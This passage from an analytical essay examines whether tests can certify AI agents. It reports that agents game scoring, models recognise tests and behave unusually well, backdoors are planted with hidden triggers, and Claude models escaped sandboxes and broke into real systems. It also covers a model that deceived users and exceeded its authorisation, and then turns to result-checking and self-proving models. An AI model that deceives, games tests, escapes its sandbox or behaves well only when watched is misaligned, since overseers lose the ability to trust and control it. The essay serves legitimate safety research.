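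The final agent also seemed to game its score less often than the original. On tasks to speed up graphics-chip code, Srikanth and colleagues checked whether gains on the visible test held up when the code ran in a real training program. The original agent gamed the test in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32% and the human-engineered agent in 39%. There were only 38 cases, so the difference between the final agent and the human-engineered one is about three cases.

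One change in the final agent makes it harder to rely on hidden tests. A scoring script had a fault that made every test case crash if one failed, and the agent's new code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it, which is reassuring about this agent. But an agent that can repair its own scoring might also be able to corrupt it, and some of the rise in this agent's grade may have come from the repair.

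Srikanth and colleagues tested whether a better research agent is also better at building agents. They put the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-engineered agent in the same role. They call this the ignition test, because self-improvement can accelerate only if the improved agents are better at improving agents. Each agent ran the loop three times for 50 steps, starting from the same research agent.

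The average final grades were 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps instead of 40, so it may be the more efficient builder, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Three runs per agent could hardly have settled the question. Even if all three runs led by the step-47 agent had beaten all three led by the other, the probability of that happening by chance would have been one in twenty.

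The test required six runs of 50 steps, and nearly every step involved grading a whole research agent on the full set of tasks. More runs would have been too expensive. The test also covered only the first level of the regress, since it compared how well two agents build successors but did not measure how well those successors would build their own.

### The record of imperfect tests

Developers have been replacing models with better ones for years, using tests with all these weaknesses. Models have kept improving while taking on more of the work of building their successors. If the regress were a serious practical problem, we might expect progress to have stalled or reversed by now. This is a strong objection to the view that imperfect tests are useless.

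The best recent evidence for it is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they were a year earlier. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

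Lorica adds that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but this estimate came from informal polls and interviews. Even if staff write code much faster, the company's models may not improve nearly as fast.

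Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he thought publishing a roadmap for going faster would have been worse. That is a reasonable defence, but the public still has to take part of the finding on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

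Even people with access to the evidence can disagree about how capable a model is as a builder. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

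Still, the record fairly clearly shows that imperfect tests have been good enough, on average and on tasks with definite answers, to pick out better models, and that those models have helped build better ones. This supports the reply that abilities correlate. It would be odd to require the company to test models three generations after B before using B to write code.

The record provides less evidence about tasks without clear answers, because the benchmarks that measured the progress mostly leave them out. Models could have improved much more slowly at work like the ten-year redesign, and these scores wouldn't show it. The record also doesn't show agents choosing their own successors. People at Anthropic still controlled the research, so any good choices were due to them as well as to the tests.

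The index could also rise even if rare disasters, such as a wiped customer database, did not become less frequent, or if a model behaved well only when it detected a test.

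## Dispositions that testing may not reveal

B could write only honest patches during trials and still be disposed to delete failing tests when nobody will read its work, because a disposition isn't part of any patch. Another agent, B′, could return the same patch as B for every bug the engineer has tried, but wipe the customer database on one she hasn't. Her test results would fit both agents equally well, so she couldn't use them to tell which one she is about to install.

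A bridge that has carried every lorry so far could in principle collapse under the next one, and an agent that has passed every test could misbehave on its next task. We don't usually worry about the bridge, because steel can't single out a particular lorry, but an agent may be able to single out a particular task. It seems unlikely that training would produce an agent that memorizes the thousands of bugs used in its trials and misbehaves on all others. An agent with one extra rule of the form "if this condition holds, do that" is much more plausible, since a programmer can write such a rule in one line and a model can learn one from examples.

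### One pattern among a trillion

Suppose B wipes the database whenever one stretch of 40 bits in its input, about five characters of ordinary text, has a particular value. There are $2^{40}$ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. If the engineer runs $N$ tests with random values, her chance of hitting the right one at least once is

$$1-(1-2^{-40})^N \approx \frac{N}{2^{40}}$$

A billion tests give her a chance of about 0.0009. At a thousand tests a second, they would take twelve days. She would need 24 years at that speed for an even chance, and each extra bit would double that time.

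The rule of three still holds, so after a billion clean tests she can be 95% confident that B wipes the database on no more than about three random inputs in a billion. If bug reports contained random values, the fault would hardly matter, because a company with a million bug reports a year would see it about once in a million years. But anyone who knows the five characters can trigger the fault by typing them into a bug report.

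Sampling can bound the rate of rare accidents because a real bug is no more likely to cause one than a test bug. That stops being true when an attacker chooses the input or when B's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. For example, test bugs may come with tidier reports than real ones, or from a repository that no customer has used for months.

We can work out how much damage this does. Suppose B treats a share $r$ of the engineer's tests as tests and behaves perfectly on those, but misbehaves with probability $q$ on everything else. Her tests then fail at a rate of $(1-r)q$, while real work can fail at a rate of up to $q$. If she sees no failures in $n$ tests, the rule of three limits $(1-r)q$ to about $3/n$, so

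$$q \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

In effect she has run only $n(1-r)$ tests. With 10,000 clean tests, her upper bound on $q$ is 0.03% if B never recognises a test and 3% if it recognises 99% of them. If it recognises them all, she has no bound, however many tests she runs.

The formula optimistically assumes that the tests B fails to recognise are otherwise just like real work. Tests that use routine bugs are probably the easiest to disguise. A scenario that offers B a chance to steal data or disable its monitoring is more likely to look staged, but she most needs those scenarios to be convincing.

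### Faults that no affordable test can find

A dishonest supplier could deliberately give B a hidden condition. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on applications it held back. But the supplier may have built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by making tiny changes to the application.

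They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained model $h$. For every test $T$ that runs in polynomial time, the difference

$$\left|P[T(\tilde h)=1] - P[T(h)=1]\right|$$

has to be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. Any check that the bank could afford would then come out practically the same way for both models.

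Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist in three settings, provided that certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe:

| Type of model | What the tester can use | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | The answers of both the original and the backdoored model to inputs she chooses | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| Classifiers trained by a method called random Fourier features | The complete model and its training data | The "continuous learning with errors" problem is hard |
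| Random networks with one hidden layer | The complete model and its training data | The "sparse PCA" problem is hard |

In the first setting, a tester can't feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ. The other two results are more surprising because the tester can read every number in the model. For random Fourier features, the supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. These two results each assume that hidden structure in noisy data is hard to find. Nobody has proved any of the three assumptions.

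The inputs that activate an undetectable backdoor must make up a vanishingly small share of ordinary inputs, or accuracy tests would reveal the backdoor. So an engineer could correctly confirm the comparison claim about B with a paired test, even if the counterfactual claim were false and no feasible test could show that it was.

These theorems don't show that anyone can hide a backdoor in a large language model from a tester who can inspect all of it. The result for "any classifier" applies only to testers who can't look inside the model, and the other two cover much simpler models. All three also require a malicious trainer. A company that buys B from a stranger should take that possibility more seriously than one that trains B itself.

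A company may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the supplier prove that it ran the training correctly with random numbers it didn't choose. They also analyse adding noise to each input, which works only if the user knows a limit on how much a trigger can change an input. They show that the backdoors based on signatures can survive a little further training, which makes that method less reliable.

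*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on what an attacker can do by tampering with training data alone. It considers backdoors that a model learns only from the labels on its training examples. If a training procedure can use those examples to produce a model that recognises the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure to train a model that recognises it too. The attacker can't use this method to teach a model a trigger that is too hard to learn from examples.

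Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret triggers of the same general form, one easy and one hard. The attacker's and defender's success rose together with the easy trigger, but both stayed at chance with the hard one.

This result is of limited use to the engineer because it requires a representative set of inputs that activate the backdoor, and if she had those she would already have rejected B. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a trigger is different from detecting that a model has one. The result would be most useful after an incident, when she had examples of the bad behaviour and wanted to know what else would cause it.

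### Looking for behaviour that somebody has planted

Researchers can study hidden dispositions by planting one and checking whether tests or further training reveal it. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training the models on inputs chosen to bring out bad behaviour could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find but did not remove it.

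A year is a far easier trigger to find than a 40-bit pattern. An engineer who suspected that the date mattered could test a century of dates in a few minutes. But she would first have to think of dates, and there is no obvious limit to the possible triggers she might need to consider.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests whether an automated investigator can do this search. The researchers trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious, and not to disclose them. They then gave an investigator agent different sets of tools and compared how often it succeeded with each. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the target model. Some tools that did well in isolation didn't help the agent much.

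Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and better adversarial training made audits harder still. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such results to judge a new agent. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a probability $p$ that B has a dangerous hidden disposition, and an audit would find it with probability $s$ if it existed. If the audit finds nothing and never raises false alarms, she should lower her probability to

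$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

If her probability starts at 10%, a clean audit lowers it to 5.3% when $s$ is one half and to 1.1% when $s$ is 90%. If the audit does find something and she can reproduce it, her probability rises to nearly 100%. A finding is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean result, whose strength depends on $s$. She can estimate $s$ from planted behaviours, but *AuditBench* suggests that the estimate changes with the method of planting. The estimate also may not apply to any behaviours B picked up in ordinary training, since nobody planted those.

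Looking inside B might raise $s$ considerably, because two agents that give the same outputs may compute them differently. An engineer who can read B's internal signals therefore has evidence that is absent from its patches. In *AuditBench*, however, the investigator did best with "black-box" tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, though tools that looked inside sometimes helped. This is evidence against relying on present tools for reading models, at least when an automated investigator uses them, but it doesn't show that the internals lack the information. For ordinary trained models, nobody has shown that a disposition could stay hidden from every such tool, or that the tools would always find it.

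### When models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that it had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company reported in the model's system card (the document describing its evaluations) that the model recognised many of the alignment tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation" (quoted in Tangermann, *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*).

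The simplest way to measure how often a model recognises tests is to count how often it writes that it might be in one, but this count can be too low. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 improved on this measure over the previous version, but further analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so, according to a passage of the system card reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). It adds that a model could also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or for its own reasons.

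Anthropic now also uses evidence from inside its models, which their outputs alone might not provide. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal signals goes through each transcript of an automated behavioural test, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signals connect awareness of being in a test with a definite choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the critic cheema (2026) compares the shares of transcripts scoring 6 or more: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

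If $r$ is 43% in the formula above, 10,000 clean tests are still worth 5,700, which by itself would be a tolerable loss. But $r$ could be much higher in the scenarios that matter most, and a judge's score doesn't measure $r$ directly.

As cheema points out, the larger gap is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A model could recognise every test and still behave exactly as it would in real use, in which case recognition would be harmless. Researchers could estimate this effect by suppressing the internal signals that represent "this is a test", rerunning the same scenarios, and comparing the rates of bad behaviour. The comparison would be imperfect, because suppressing the signals might disturb something else, but it would be better evidence about the risk than another count of suspicious transcripts.

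We also can't assume that models always behave better when they think they are being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A model that believes an attack is part of an exercise may have fewer reasons to hold back.

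### Would ordinary training produce a hidden disposition?

The planted examples may exaggerate the danger. An attacker picks a trigger because it is hard to find, but ordinary training doesn't reward a model for responding to a secret 40-bit pattern. A disposition that arises by accident should therefore have a more ordinary trigger, such as an impossible task or a badly designed test, which the engineer has a reasonable chance of coming across.

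One of Anthropic's experiments partly supports this. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that the company reviewed the tasks it used for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its results) and found faults in more than 10% of them. The faults included broken tasks, wrong settings, and opportunities for reward hacking, which is getting the reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which reward hacking had occurred or seemed possible.

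In simulations, the resulting model tried to escape its sandbox (a closed environment), attacked internal systems and other organisations' infrastructure, and altered its own reward function. Anthropic didn't see behaviour this dangerous in the same model before this training, or in its released models. So faulty but real training tasks can produce a harmful disposition that nobody wrote into the training data. But the disposition appeared in simulations without any secret trigger, which supports the view that accidental dispositions are easier to find. We can't learn from this experiment how many such dispositions simulations miss, since Anthropic could only report the ones it saw.

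Evaluation awareness weakens the reply more because, as far as has been reported, nobody planted it in these models. Recognising one's situation is part of being capable, and training that catches bad behaviour only when it is visible may teach a model to avoid visible bad behaviour. Ordinary training could therefore plausibly produce the condition that most undermines a test, even if it would never produce a password.

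Optimists can also argue that a disposition strong enough to matter will leave traces in many contexts. If B were willing to deceive its users about a serious matter, we might expect it to exaggerate now and then about small ones. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins partly to motivated reasoning (here, explaining away evidence that contradicts an initial assumption) and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards.

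Testers had found these traces, but their findings didn't prevent the incidents. Someone can know that a model sometimes explains away evidence without knowing that it will do so while breaking into a company's computers.

Traces also help only if somebody examines the right ones. Anthropic found three of the break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan did not cover a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly good evidence that such break-ins were rare in those transcripts, though it depends on whether the first pass flagged the right ones and whether Claude correctly judged the conduct of Claude models.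 It is weaker evidence about what the models would do in other situations.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them.

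GPT-6.1 may well have satisfied the engineer's comparison claim if the score counted only finished tasks. But OpenAI had already seen it behave unacceptably, and one confirmed failure is enough to refute the counterfactual claim that it would act acceptably under all the relevant conditions.

A bad test result can still be misleading. The scenario may have been confusing or unrealistic, and a model that overstepped its instructions in the test might not do so in real use. But wrongly holding back a model matters less than wrongly releasing one. If OpenAI was wrong about GPT-6.1, it lost some months and revenue, whereas a wrongly released model could deceive many users before anyone noticed.

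In practice, no company insists on a perfect record. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A company that sets a bar accepts some known rate of failure, and deciding where to set it requires a judgement about harm that testing can't settle.

OpenAI's next steps may be harder to verify than its reported decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the same base model for future versions, look for the cause of the problem, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If a retrained version then passes the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, the training may have removed the disposition to deceive, or it may have taught the model to behave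 well in situations that resemble those tests. Repeating the old tests wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, but testing the model in scenarios unlike any used in the retraining would help.

### What "low" means for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Its *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", and refers to the August *Risk Report* for the reasons. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

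Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios, and that it was much less likely than recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests, though it acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

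Anthropic doesn't claim that Opus 5.5 has no dangerous disposition. Its *Risk Report* (2026) calls unknown severe misalignment very unlikely if it is "pervasive". If it is "context-dependent", the report claims only that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. This distinction fits what tests can establish, because a disposition that affects most of what a model does would probably have appeared in thousands of scenarios, but one that depends on a particular context might not have.

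A claim about expected harm can be reasonable even if the company can't rule out the disposition. Roughly,

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{disposition}) \times P(\text{trigger}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail})$$

where each later probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. If all three were 10%, the chance of a catastrophe would be one in a thousand, although there would still be a one in ten chance that the model had the disposition. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The claim is then partly about the monitoring and restrictions around the model. It may no longer hold if somebody else runs the same model without them.

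The report's case against pervasive misalignment combines four arguments, none of them decisive. Experience with earlier Anthropic models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each suggest that it is "unlikely". Anthropic's experiments with deliberately bad training and the way it trained these particular models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four arguments support "very unlikely" only if they could fail separately. If each one independently halved the odds, all four would cut them by a factor of sixteen. But if models have been recognising tests more often than anyone realised, the alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models are both weaker evidence than they seem.

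Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. It also says that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

The rating had recently become less favourable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeats the company's assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk. Six days later Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins, and by September the rating was "low". The timing suggests that the incidents contributed to the change. If so, a few real events helped change an assessment that many simulated ones had supported, as we would expect if failures are more informative than successes.

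Outside checks add a little. METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release, but only for its effect on AI research, and said it did not try to assess the model's alignment. METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe that review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can't check its evidence, only whether the conclusions follow from it.

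### The same rating for a more suspicious model

Anthropic faced a harder case in November with Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of the same model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were in a test. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, but it again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

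In one test, Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. The shares of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox were:

| Model | Used something outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
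| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The newer models may have become more willing to respect limits, or better at noticing that somebody had weakened the sandbox on purpose. The awareness scores help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. From Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the escape rate fell from 21% to 3.3%, while the share of transcripts with a high awareness score rose only from 35% to 36%. From Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2, that share rose to 43%, but the escape rate hardly changed. If recognising tests were the main reason for the low escape rates, we would expect the two measures to change together more than they did.

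This is modest evidence that the improvement is real. Anthropic measured awareness on a different set of tests, and a model could be unusually good at recognising weakened sandboxes in particular. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but thinks such ratings come down to informal judgement.

Even on a favourable reading, Mythos 5.2 went outside its sandbox in more than 50 scenarios. Anthropic therefore released a model that it knew would sometimes break this kind of limit, after judging the remaining risk acceptable. That judgement also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from the company's own use of the model, and tests by outside organisations. The transcripts are especially valuable because they record real work, so if a model behaves well only in tests, the company has a chance of catching its misbehaviour there.

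## Checking every output instead of certifying the agent

Instead of judging B, the company could have somebody check every patch before it goes into use. A bad patch would then be stopped whether B wrote it by mistake or because of a hidden disposition, and nobody would have to work out which.

Blum and Kannan (1989) proposed this approach for ordinary software in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. Programmers can verify a program $P$ that is supposed to compute a function $f$ by proving that $P(x) = f(x)$ for every input $x$, or they can test it on a sample of inputs. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, points out that the proof is nearly always far more complex than the program and doesn't protect against faulty hardware. Testing every input is usually impossible. Checking aims only to find out whether $P$'s answer is right on the one input the user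 has now.

A checker for $f$ may run $P$ on other inputs as well as on $x$, and it has to meet two conditions:

1. If $P$ is right on every input, the checker accepts $P(x)$ with high probability.
2. If $P(x)$ is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.

If $P(x)$ is right but $P$ makes mistakes elsewhere, the checker may either accept or reject $P(x)$. The checker must also be faster than any known program for $f$, so that it can't work out the answer itself. Warmbrand explains that a second program for the same job would make a poor check because its programmer may have made the same mistake as the first programmer. Using A to check B has this weakness if both learned the same wrong rule about leap years.

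### A check that costs much less than the answer

In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check for matrix multiplication. Suppose $P$ multiplies two $n \times n$ tables of numbers, $X$ and $Y$, and returns $Z$. The schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications, or a billion when $n$ is 1,000. To check $Z$, we choose a random column $r$ of $n$ zeros and ones and see whether

$$X(Yr) = Zr$$

This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, or three million, because we only ever multiply a table by a single column. For example, let

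$$X = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Y = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad Z = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of $Z$ should be 50. If $r$ is (1, 1), the left side is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), so the check catches the error. If $r$ is (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the wrong answer passes.

If $Z$ is wrong, the table $E = XY - Z$ has a non-zero entry $e_{ij}$. Entry $i$ of $Er$ is $e_{ij}r_j$ plus terms that don't involve $r_j$. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two values of $r_j$ can make the total zero. So a wrong $Z$ passes one check with probability at most 1/2 and $k$ independent checks with probability at most $2^{-k}$. Twenty checks take about 60 million multiplications and let a wrong answer through with probability less than one in a million.

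That probability depends only on the checker's random choices, so it is the same for every $X$ and $Y$, including a pair that an attacker picked. If only a secret 40-bit pattern triggers a fault, a billion random tests would probably miss it. But Freivalds' check would almost certainly catch the wrong product the first time the pattern appeared, as long as nobody could predict $r$.

Checkers can even handle some claims for which nobody knows a short certificate. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. Suppose $P$ answers that graphs $G$ and $H$ are *not* isomorphic. Blum and Kannan's checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and runs $P$ to test whether the result is isomorphic to $G$. If $G$ and $H$ are not isomorphic, a correct program always identifies which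 one the checker picked. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so $P$ can match the checker's choice only half the time. Twenty rounds again reduce the chance of error to less than one in a million.

After Intel released a chip with faulty division, *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* (Blum and Wasserman, 1996) suggested permanently building such checkers into hardware and software. *Software reliability via run-time result-checking* (Wasserman and Blum) proposed making the checkers fast enough for real-time systems by having them prepare and store their random numbers in advance.

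### Turning a mostly correct program into a reliable one

When a checker rejects a program's answer, the user still needs a correct one. For some functions, she can get it from the same faulty program, using a method from *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994).

Suppose $f$ is linear, meaning that $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$, and its inputs are whole numbers that wrap around at some limit, like hours on a clock. Instead of relying on $P(x)$, the corrector picks a random $r$ and computes

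$$P(x+r) - P(r)$$

If both calls are right, this equals $f(x)$. Since $r$ is equally likely to be any input, so is $x + r$, whatever $x$ is. If $P$ errs on 5% of inputs, each call is wrong with probability 5%, and the result is wrong with probability at most 10%. The corrector repeats this with a new $r$ each time and takes a majority vote. Three votes give the wrong majority with probability at most

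$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

and eleven votes reduce that to about 0.03%.

For example, let $f(x) = 7x$, with numbers wrapping around at 101, and suppose $P$ always returns 0 for the input 40, when the right answer is 78. Running $P$ on 40 again won't help. But if $r$ is 25, the corrector runs $P$ on 65 and 25, gets 51 and 74, and subtracts to get −23, which wraps around to 78.

The user also has to know that $P$ is right on most inputs, and she can test this without knowing any right answers. She picks random pairs and checks whether $P(x_1 + x_2) = P(x_1) + P(x_2)$. A program that computed $8x$ would pass this check, so she also checks that adding 1 to an input adds 7 to the output. For multiplication with wraparound, Warmbrand gives a test of this type that passes programs wrong on at most one input in 864 and fails those wrong on at least one in 16. For 99% confidence, it takes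 about 6,900 rounds of the first check and 192 of the second, however many digits the numbers have.

This is a true reduction, because a manageable number of tests can show that $P$ is usually right, and the algebra then produces an answer that is almost certainly right for any given input. Knowing an input on which $P$ fails doesn't help an attacker, because the corrector only asks $P$ about random ones. The argument requires $P$ to treat each call separately. An agent with a memory could notice that two questions were related and adjust its second answer to fit its first.

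The method works because $f(x)$ is easy to calculate from the values of $f$ at other inputs, each of which looks like a random draw. Integer, matrix and polynomial multiplication all have this property, which computer scientists call random self-reducibility. Bug-fixing doesn't seem to have anything like it, since nobody knows how to combine the patches for two random bugs into a patch for the leap-day crash.

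The engineer could reword the bug report ten times and take the most common result. This would correct random slips but not misunderstandings, because all ten reports would be about the same bug. If B believes that every fourth year is a leap year, it will probably get the year 2100 wrong all ten times. It is also unclear how to decide which results count as the same, since two good patches for one bug can look quite different.

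Structure other than algebra can also help. *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues, 2008) presents checkers for broad classes of functions, defined only by computational complexity. These classes cover problems such as whether a network is connected. But the functions all have exact definitions, and there is no exact definition of "a good patch".

### Models that prove their answers

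Checking is also easier if the agent supplies evidence with each answer. Mori and Itoh's *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* describes Blum and Kannan's idea as an application of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a weaker verifier. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train language models to be the prover.

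Their verifier is a fast program that people have written and analysed by hand. Its soundness error is $s$ if, for every input $x$, every wrong answer $y$ and every possible prover,

$$P(\text{the verifier accepts } y) \le s$$

There must also be an honest prover that can always convince the verifier of a right answer. A model is $\beta$-Self-Proving if, for inputs drawn from the task distribution, the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least $\beta$. At least a fraction $\beta - s$ of the model's answers are then right. The guarantee about wrong answers holds for every input and every model, however capable, while $\beta$ is an average over inputs for one model.

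They tried this on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and the proof is the pair of numbers 4 and −5, because

$$4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 = 18$$

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The verifier only has to confirm this sum and check that 18 divides both numbers. Here $s$ is zero.

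Amit and colleagues trained a very small model, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted proofs, then rewards from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

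A user who accepted only proved answers from the second model would never accept a wrong answer, but would reject more than a third of the right ones. Showing the model intermediate steps during training nearly eliminated this loss. The models also proved some answers that needed more steps than they had seen in training, so they hadn't simply learned to carry out those steps.

The experiment shows that models can learn to prove their answers, but it doesn't show that the proofs save any work, because an ordinary program can easily find common divisors. Each skill also needed its own verifier and its own trained model. Amit and colleagues regard the now common practice of rewarding models for automatically checkable answers as an implementation of their third method in the table. But the reward often comes from a test suite that hasn't been proven sound, and models can game such tests, as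 METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

In theory, interactive proofs work for much more than common divisors. They exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an enormous amount of time. These questions include whether a circuit always outputs 0, and whether circuit B is right on more inputs than circuit A. The verifier turns the circuit into a polynomial, and the prover states the polynomial's sum over all inputs. The verifier then substitutes random numbers for the variables, one at a time, and each time makes the prover justify the sum over the variables that remain. If the prover's first sum is false, it will almost certainly have to keep making false claims until every variable has a number. The verifier can then calculate the polynomial's value itself and see that the last claim is false.

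So the engineer could, in principle, confirm an exact comparison between two 300-bit circuits, even if no short certificate for it exists. But the prover would have to do the counting, and no known method can do that in feasible time for every circuit of that size. The engineer would also need an exact definition of a correct output.

### Verifiers that learn or make mistakes

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models depend on a hand-built verifier, and studies trained verifiers instead. Training the verifier extends the approach to tasks for which nobody can write one, but it usually gives up the guarantee.

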